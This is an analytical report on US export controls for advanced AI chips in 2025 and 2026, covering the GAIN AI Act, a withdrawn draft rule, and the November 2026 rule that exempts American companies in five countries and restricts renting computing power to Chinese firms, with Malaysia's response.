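In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies would propose complete packages for foreign customers, containing chips, servers, cloud services, AI models, security measures and applications. Each proposal had to name its target countries and explain who would build, own and operate the data centres. The government would help the chosen groups with diplomacy and finance, including federal loans and guarantees. In October the department asked for public comment on how to run the programme.

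Packages still had to comply with existing export controls, including licence requirements. The order therefore could not replace universal status in the Gulf, where the licence requirement was the obstacle. The hyperscalers are well placed to assemble a complete package because they already own most of its parts, but the order did not reserve the programme for them. A neocloud could join with Nvidia and an AI developer and apply on the same terms.

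### The GAIN AI Act

The closest thing to a revival of universal status came from Congress. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, proposed the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act. The version printed in the Congressional Record (2025) in September was an amendment to the annual defence bill. It opened with the aim of giving Americans, including small businesses, start-ups and universities, priority access to chips.

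The bill mainly targeted sales to China. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* explains that a company seeking a licence to sell advanced chips to a "country of concern" would have had to certify that it had first offered the chips to American buyers through a public notice. About two dozen countries were in this category. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) adds that chip makers would have had to fill all outstanding American orders first and could not have offered foreign buyers a better price. While chips were scarce, some American company would nearly always have wanted them, so the right of first refusal would have worked much like a ban. Brookings argued that this would damage the global market for American chips.

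Another clause, which mattered more to cloud companies, would have let "trusted entities" export chips without government licences, according to investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (2025). Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic supported the bill and favoured this clause, which would have made it easier for the cloud companies to equip their data centres abroad.

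Microsoft and Amazon's support for the bill is better evidence of what they wanted than anything they said about the framework. Microsoft had asked in February 2025 for certified data centres without numerical limits, and the bill's exemption for trusted companies comes close to that. But as buyers of enormous numbers of chips, both companies would also have gained from a law that gave them priority over Chinese customers, and they might have supported the bill for that reason alone. Outlook Business' *Amazon Joins Microsoft to Push AI Bill* emphasises this preferential access and reports Nvidia's warning that the bill would distort the market.

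The Senate passed the amendment in October 2025, in a package of supposedly uncontroversial additions to the defence bill, but the House version did not contain it. In November White House officials urged members of Congress to reject it, according to Bloomberg's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025). By 3 December lawmakers had left it out of the final text, as Bloomberg's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported. Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* counts this as a defeat for Microsoft and Amazon, which despite their influence in Washington could not get an exemption through Congress against the combined opposition of Nvidia and the White House. The administration was then loosening export controls on China, and in January 2026 BIS allowed case-by-case approval of sales of Nvidia's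 H200 there.

A year later Congress returned to the subject with three other bills. By July 2026 there was a move to add them to the next defence bill, which Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, called a new escalation in the technology rivalry with China. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was necessary, agreed to attach them, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congress had yet to pass the package. The bills would do the following:

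- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips of the Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, to China for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment.

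Faisal's account of the country deals mentions no exemption for trusted American companies, but it does mention a new private requirement that treats cloud companies differently. Nvidia announced on 30 November that neoclouds outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for American government audits. If Nvidia does not require the same of hyperscalers, smaller companies will have a compliance duty, imposed by Nvidia rather than a regulator, that their largest competitors do not have.

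### The draft rule of early 2026

BIS's first attempt at the promised replacement, titled "AI Action Plan Implementation", reached the White House in late February 2026. The draft was not public, but reporters obtained details while other departments were reviewing it. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported on 6 March that, under the draft, companies would need American permission for virtually all AI chip exports, to any country.

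The requirements grew with the size of the order. Tom's Hardware and TrendForce, a market research firm that summarises the reports by Bloomberg and Reuters, describe three levels:

| GB300s | H100-equivalents | Requirements in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | Up to about 3,800 | A quicker licence review, with some exemptions |
| More than 1,000 but fewer than 200,000 | About 3,800 to 758,000 | Government clearance before applying for a licence, disclosure of business activities, possible inspections |
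| 200,000 or more, for one company in one country | About 758,000 or more | Talks with the host government, security commitments and investment in American AI infrastructure |

A Fudan University analysis traces the middle level to the validated end-user programme, since in both cases a company earns trust through an official review. The two are similar in that respect, but validation replaced a company's later licences, while clearance under the draft still had to be followed by a licence application.

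The investment condition extended the terms of the Emirati deal to the rest of the world. At $28,600 each, 200,000 GB300s would cost about $5.7 billion, excluding buildings and power. According to TrendForce, the draft referred to "matching" investment but didn't set a ratio. Tom's Hardware calculated that a dollar-for-dollar condition would double the cost of the chips. That is too pessimistic, because an investor in a Texas data centre owns part of a business that may well make money. The real cost is any return the investor gives up by not investing elsewhere. Still, a country that wanted a large cluster would have had to raise about twice the capital.

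It is also unclear whether investment would have been required. TrendForce lists it together with security commitments, but *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* (Freifeld, 2026), a Reuters report based on a copy of the plan, describes a choice between investment and security guarantees. The difference would have mattered a great deal to a poorer country with a good security record.

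The Commerce Department denied that it was bringing the framework back. In a statement on 5 March, it called the framework "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". It said officials were discussing how to formalise the approach of the Middle East agreements.

The denial was fair in some respects, since the draft had no country tiers or fixed national allocations, and its reported terms gave American cloud companies no separate status. For close allies, however, the draft was stricter than the framework. Under the framework's Tier 1 exception, a German company could have bought 2,000 GB300s for a Frankfurt data centre by signing a certification. Under the draft, it would have needed clearance and then a licence. Both shared their most controversial feature, a worldwide licence requirement. People who had seen the draft told Reuters that it, too, seemed quite burdensome.

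A hyperscaler would probably have preferred universal status to the draft. Under the draft, it could have put more than 7% of its fleet in one country, but it would have needed licences for each project and the host government's cooperation for the largest ones. But its experienced compliance staff and long record of investment in the United States would have given it an advantage in that process over a new Malaysian competitor.

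Commerce withdrew the draft on 13 March, about two weeks after sending it for review. In Bloomberg's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026), an official said that any discussions had been preliminary. A former official, speaking to Reuters, attributed the withdrawal to disagreement within the administration about how to reconcile American dominance in AI with national security. The framework's text remained in the regulations, and BIS did not publish a replacement for another eight months.

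## The November 2026 rule and its exemption for American companies

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) repealed the framework on 19 November 2026, eight months after the Commerce Department withdrew its first attempt at a replacement. It also created two licence requirements. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American. They also need a licence, even for an American buyer, if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies from China or another embargoed country.

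In most countries the repeal changed little in practice, since BIS had never enforced the framework, but Malaysia was an exception. From 19 November, a French or Malaysian company needed a licence to order 20,000 H100-equivalents for a data centre in Johor, while an American company still did not.

Like the framework, this is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce relied on the 2018 export control law to skip the usual advance notice. BIS normally writes export controls itself, but BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written this one.

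### What BIS repealed and what it kept

The worldwide licence requirement is gone, along with the parts of the framework meant to soften it. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an article for investors, lists the Tier 1 exception, the small-order exemption and the limits on each country among the deletions. Even on paper, a German carmaker no longer has to sign a certification to equip its own data centre. An Indian cloud company no longer has to share an allocation with its competitors, and a Polish company can build in Frankfurt on the same terms as a German one.

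BIS also dropped its control on the weights of advanced closed models, including its claim over weights that foreign developers produced on controlled chips. This removed one advantage the framework would have given American and allied clouds. An American developer can now let a Brazilian cloud company host its best model without a licence for the weights, although the Brazilian company needs a licence for new chips to run the model.

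According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept two pieces of the framework: the exception for companies that develop, manufacture or store chips, and the worldwide reach of American law over foreign-made chips, which BIS needs for the new licence requirements.

BIS also restored the older licence requirements for countries in its national security, missile proliferation and arms embargo groups. The exemption for American companies does not cover these countries. Saudi Arabia was in the missile group when BIS first used it for AI chips in 2023. If Saudi Arabia is still in that group, Microsoft needs a licence to equip a data centre in Riyadh but not in Johor.

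It is less clear whether the restored requirement covers the United Arab Emirates. In July 2026, BIS (2026) took the country off the missile list and moved it to a group eligible for more licence exceptions. If the requirement follows the current lists, it no longer covers the Emirates, and the eight American companies that BIS had named as able to receive chips there without a licence have lost their advantage over G42. That would be odd only four months after BIS named those companies, so it may have kept a separate requirement for the country.

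### Whether validated status survives

Universal and national status lost most of their purpose with the repeal, because companies no longer have country allocations to avoid. But both statuses were built on the 2024 programme for data centres, which the repeal did not necessarily end.

Gayed gives conflicting accounts of whether BIS ended validated status for data centres. He reports that BIS removed the data-centre programme from section 748.15 of the export regulations, which would end that status altogether, but elsewhere in the same article he says BIS removed only the programme's caps. BIS did amend Part 748, which contains the programme, but either change would have required that. BIS's own summary of the rule does not mention validated status.

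The 2024 programme was of little use in Malaysia while chips could be shipped there without a licence. A French or Malaysian cloud company would now benefit greatly from it, because without validated status the company cannot promise its tenants or its bank that the next batch of chips will arrive.

### Why these five countries

The five countries, which include Malaysia and Singapore, were all in Tier 2 under the framework. BIS chose them because they present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". A year earlier, Cotton (2025), a Republican senator, had written to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about smuggling through Malaysia, which he called "a high-risk transshipment point".

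Cotton had asked for something milder than a licence requirement. He credited Malaysian officials with starting to crack down on smuggling, and suggested that the United States help them find out who really owned new data-centre companies. He also wanted software on the chips to make diversion harder, and faster customs clearance for shipments that had it. He reasoned that less smuggling would mean more American business in Southeast Asia.

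Brazil stands out because the best-known smuggling cases involve Asian companies. Johnson links the timing of the rule to one of them, Megaspeed, which he describes as Chinese. It reportedly made $12 billion in deals for Nvidia's chips, some of which may have ended up in China. On 23 November, four days after the rule took effect, BIS added seven companies from Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. Three of the seven have Megaspeed in their names, according to the Japanese news report *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

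The Commerce Secretary can add further countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, stricter export controls and blacklisting of the companies involved. Under the framework, a government could have doubled its country's allocation by giving security assurances, but the summary of the new rule includes no comparable reward.

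### Who qualifies for the exemption, and who reports

A buyer in one of the five countries is exempt if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. BIS does not require a minimum size, a record of federal contracts or any chips elsewhere, so an American start-up that wants to serve only Southeast Asia qualifies on the same terms as Amazon.

The word "or" matters here, as it did for universal status. Read literally, the rule exempts a Japanese cloud group's subsidiary if the subsidiary itself is headquartered in California. That subsidiary could put chips in Johor that its parent in Tokyo would need a licence for. BIS may not have meant this. But if this reading holds, large foreign groups will have an easy way to get the exemption, and companies too small to have an American subsidiary will lose the most.

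Morrison Foerster describes the exempt company as the "ultimate consignee" or the end user, meaning the company that finally receives or uses the chips. An American cloud company can therefore lease a hall from a Malaysian landlord and install its own chips. Whether the exemption applies is less clear if a Malaysian company buys the chips and leases all of them to Microsoft, because the recipient is then Malaysian but the user is American. Developers in Johor want to know because their choice of who owns the servers affects how they finance the building.

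Whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips must report, and in practice this will often be Nvidia or a server maker. The American cloud company has to report only when it moves chips itself, for example from its site in Singapore to one in Thailand. Gayed says the reports are monthly, under a new section 743.10, and gives 1 December 2026 as both the start of the first cycle and the first deadline. In its summary, BIS mentions only "certain reporting requirements" and doesn't describe their content.

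Monthly reports from sellers will reach BIS sooner, but if the worry is that chips leave Malaysia after delivery, they are a poor substitute for the inventories and inspections that came with universal status. A seller knows what it shipped, when and to whom, but usually knows much less about what the buyer did next.

The exemption also relies heavily on the assumption that American companies do not smuggle. Chinese buyers have set up shell companies in third countries, as Anthropic told BIS in 2025, and they could set one up in Delaware with an office in San Jose. The headquarters test of 2023 would still apply if a Chinese company owned it openly. But if the owner on paper was an individual with no visible ties to China, the seller might well treat the company as American, and BIS would learn of the sale from a report after the chips had shipped. An applicant for universal status had to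 show who owned it before receiving anything. Under the new rule, BIS expects sellers to investigate their customers' ownership, so a careful seller could catch the shell company, but BIS no longer checks ownership itself before the chips ship.

### Renting chips to Chinese companies

The other new control addresses the gap that let Chinese companies rent chips they could not buy. The law firm Wiley traces the gap to a January 2009 BIS opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network is not an export. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), Wiley concludes that the new rule considerably narrows this position but does not quite overturn it.

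BIS did this by regulating the chips instead of their rental. A seller needs a licence to ship chips that it knows will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. An owner who later takes on such customers also needs a licence, because the rule treats the change of use as a new transfer. BIS will decide applications case by case, with no presumption of approval or denial.

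Whether the control applies depends on where the customers have their headquarters, so a data centre in Malaysia or Norway falls under it if enough of its computing power goes to ByteDance. Some press coverage gets this wrong; Johnson, for example, describes the control as covering data centres in embargoed countries.

Twelve million TPP is not very much:

- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,831 ≈ 758 H100s
- 12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 GB300s

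The 200 GB300s fit into three racks and cost about $5.7 million at the price estimated for the Gulf sales. Under the earlier training assumptions, a cluster of this size would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. BIS evidently wanted to cover much more than frontier training, and it mentions running advanced models as well as training them. The framework had restricted rentals only for training above 10^26 operations, so the new rule is far stricter in this respect.

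A low threshold also makes it harder to split an order. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the computing power across "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100-equivalents from each of ten unconnected providers. This arrangement would be nearly useless for training one large model, which needs fast links between chips, but would work reasonably well for running a smaller model for customers.

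The law firms' descriptions leave some doubt about whether BIS applies the limit to each customer or to all of a provider's customers from embargoed countries combined. Wiley writes of computing power provided to "an entity" from an embargoed country, and Morrison Foerster of power provided to "companies". A cloud provider with ten Chinese customers renting 100 H100-equivalents each would exceed the limit and need a licence if BIS counts them together, but would be far below the limit if BIS counts each customer separately. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the counting method to be important subjects for comments.

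### The exception for recommender systems

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media use to choose what each user sees. It reasoned that they do not pose the same threat to national security. This exemption could be very large. ByteDance owns TikTok, whose main feature is a recommender system, and CSIS had expected ByteDance to lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia by 2027. If ByteDance filled a tenth of that capacity with GB300s, it would have about 35,000 of them, more than 170 times the threshold. How many of those chips would need a licence depends on how many serve recommendations.

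The same chips can be used to recommend videos and to train a language model. The building's owner can see how much power the servers draw and how much data goes in and out, but it may not see what the tenant is running. A cloud provider that operates the servers can see more, though it might have to inspect its customers' work more closely than they would like. BIS expects "robust due diligence" from data centres, and a signed statement about recommender systems from a tenant like ByteDance would hardly meet that standard.

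### The 90-day deadline

Data centres that provided more than the threshold to such customers before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". The wording suggests that BIS has limited power over chips already in place. It may not be able to stop a rental that involves no new shipment, but it can refuse the owner its next generation of chips, a threat that cloud companies will take seriously.

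Morrison Foerster also notes that BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" in the rule about the legal status of earlier data centres with such customers. An owner that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions may not welcome the suggestion that its business was always legally doubtful, and may hesitate to apply for a licence if the application could later be used as evidence against it.

### Whether American clouds are bound too

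American companies are subject to the remote-access control, at least abroad. BIS exempted them only from the five-country requirement, and it applies the remote-access control to data centres "wherever located". Microsoft can equip a site in Johor without a licence, but if the site is to provide 5,000 H100-equivalents to a Chinese company, its supplier needs one. A Malaysian competitor with the same customer would need a licence under both the five-country requirement and the remote-access control.

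The rule seems not to cover data centres inside the United States, despite the words "wherever located". BIS's control applies to exports, to reexports between foreign countries and to transfers within a foreign country. Selling a server to a data centre in Virginia is normally none of these, and BIS's summary refers to "overseas" data centres. If this is right, a Chinese company that loses its computing power in Malaysia could still rent chips in Virginia from an American provider. American cloud providers would then gain some business, though they had not asked for it. BIS could defend this result because American officials can monitor and cut off a customer in Virginia more easily than one in Malaysia.

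### The exemption compared with universal status

| | Universal status, 2025 | Exemption, since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States or one of 18 partners | Headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States |
| Application | Required, with a unanimous decision by four departments | None |
| Vetting of the company | Ownership, military ties, suppliers, finances | None by BIS in advance |
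| Countries covered | All outside Tier 3 | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil |
| Geographic limits | Shares of the company's total computing power | None |
| Security duties | FedRAMP High, guards or alarms, vetted staff, yearly audit | None attached to the exemption |
| Effect of size | A larger fleet allowed more chips abroad | None |
| Reports | By the company, four a year | By the seller, monthly |
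| Renting to Chinese companies | Allowed, except for training the most advanced closed models | Licence needed above 12 million TPP |

Universal status depended on both vetting and nationality. BIS has since narrowed the favoured group from 19 countries to one and dropped the vetting for the companies that remain.

Small American clouds gain from this compared with universal status. They don't have to prepare an application or pay for an annual audit, and without the percentage limits, the size of their domestic fleet no longer matters. The exemption does at least as much for them as for the American hyperscalers, the only beneficiaries named in Gayed's headline about a carve-out in five countries. Oracle may have gained the most, because its planned investment in Malaysia would have exceeded the 7% limit.

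The rule's effect on Japanese and European clouds depends on the country. In the five countries, they are worse off than they would have been with universal status, and they now face the same licensing rules as local companies. In Poland, India or Chile, they are better off because they can buy any number of chips without a licence. A French company that wants to expand mainly within the European Union should prefer the new rule. Nebius, a neocloud based in the Netherlands, would have reason to dislike the rule if it wanted to compete with CoreWeave in Singapore.

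The five countries include Malaysia, where the framework would have mattered most. The advantage may spread if Commerce adds more countries, but it is unclear whether American companies would automatically be exempt there, because BIS describes the exemption as applying to "these five countries".

### A data centre in Johor under both rules

Suppose four cloud companies each want 20,000 H100-equivalents in Johor, with no Chinese customers. The first is an American neocloud with 30,000 elsewhere, and the second is a French company of the same size. The third is a hyperscaler with a million elsewhere, and the fourth is a Malaysian company with none elsewhere.

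Under universal status, the neocloud and the French company could each have placed

*x* ≤ 0.07 × (30,000 + *x*), or *x* ≤ 2,258

in Malaysia. For the rest of the plan they would have needed national status or a licence. The hyperscaler could have placed all 20,000 there under universal status, with room for another 55,000.

| Company | Framework, had BIS enforced it | May 2025 to November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
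|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler | All 20,000 under universal status | No licence | No licence, seller reports |
| American neocloud | 2,258 under universal status, or 20,000 with national status or a licence | No licence | No licence, seller reports |
| French company | The same as the American neocloud | No licence | Licence |
| Malaysian company | 20,000 with national status or a licence | No licence | Licence |

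The framework would have treated the two smaller companies, one American and one French, alike and the hyperscaler differently. The new rule instead treats American companies differently from all others. It gives the American neocloud no freedom it lacked in the previous 18 months. The neocloud has an advantage only because its French and Malaysian competitors now need licences.

The size of that advantage depends on how BIS handles their applications. If it approves most of them within a month or two, the delay is a nuisance for the French company. If it takes a year, the American neocloud could fill its data centre and sign up the customers before the French company receives a single chip. BIS had little time to establish a record in the first two weeks.

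If each company wanted to rent a quarter of its chips to ByteDance to train a language model, all four would need a licence, because 5,000 H100-equivalents come to about 79 million TPP, more than six times the threshold. Without a licence, each could rent less than 4% of its chips in Johor to companies from embargoed countries. An American owner that had counted on Chinese customers therefore also has a serious problem, even though its chips can enter Malaysia freely.

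### Malaysia's response

Malaysia has the most to lose of the five countries. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts investment in its data centres at nearly $100 billion since 2021, and reports analysts' warnings that closer scrutiny of AI chips could slow the industry's growth. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, puts the figure for data centres and cloud computing at 123.5 billion ringgit in the first nine months of 2026. Projects that depend on demand from Chinese companies are most at risk.

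Lenders had begun to pull back before the rule appeared. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026), published on 13 November, reports that banking executives estimated about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres had come to a halt. The prospect of new controls and the smuggling investigations probably both contributed.

The government at first responded cooperatively, telling data centres to comply and asking Washington what compliance involved. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, wanted clarification on the licences and on services that data centres provide to third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). The question about third parties is sensible because Malaysia has many colocation companies, which may not know who rents computing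 power from their tenants. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that Malaysia planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once it had the official requirements. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) describes calls within the country for guidance and support for companies.

Malaysia was also considering a law that would let the government monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) dates the proposal to 12 November, a week before the rule took effect. If the law passes and works, Malaysia would have a good argument for being taken off the list. But BIS has not published conditions for removal, so Malaysian officials cannot know how much monitoring would be enough.

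The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that by 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim had accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere. He had concerns about the restrictions, but said Malaysia also had to consider the American companies that invest in its semiconductor industry. His position is almost the reverse of the rule, which exempts American buyers from the five-country licence but requires it for all others. Malaysia can refuse to enforce that distinction, but it cannot make Nvidia ship chips to a French company without a licence.

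Lenders' caution may help American clouds. CSIS had predicted that, under the framework, owners of unfinished Malaysian data centres would lease them to companies that could install chips immediately. The exemption creates the same incentive without the notice periods that came with universal status. It is too early to see this effect in signed leases, and some owners may be unable to finish their buildings.

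### Other governments, Congress and the cloud companies

Singapore was reviewing the controls on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil do not appear to have taken a prominent public position by early December. They have less built capacity at stake than Malaysia and may prefer to see how BIS handles the first applications.

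John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as closing loopholes that China had exploited for years. His statement, in Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), is about Chinese access to chips and does not mention the preference for American companies. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats asked for records of a chip-diversion investigation in Singapore involving Nvidia, to find out whether officials had mishandled it.

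Gayed, one of the few commentators to discuss the exemption at length, approves of it. He correctly says that the rule explicitly favours American companies over foreign competitors. He also calls it one of the largest deregulatory reversals in modern technology policy, but this is true only of the regulations on paper, because BIS had not enforced the framework's limits. For data centres in Malaysia, the new rule tightens restrictions.

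None of the large cloud companies, American or foreign, appears to have commented publicly in the first two weeks. The American companies have little reason to draw attention to an exemption that gives them much of what they asked for. In February 2025, Microsoft wanted an end to the numerical limits, and Oracle wanted the government not to interfere. Microsoft also wanted to keep the requirement for secure, certified data centres, but BIS did not include one in the exemption.

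Foreign cloud providers have more to gain from the comment period. They could ask BIS to extend the exemption to companies from close allies, or to let any company earn it by passing a security review, as the 2024 programme did in countries where chips needed a licence. BIS would struggle to reject the second request on security grounds alone, since a French company with audited data centres and known owners may well be a safer recipient than an American start-up that nobody has checked.
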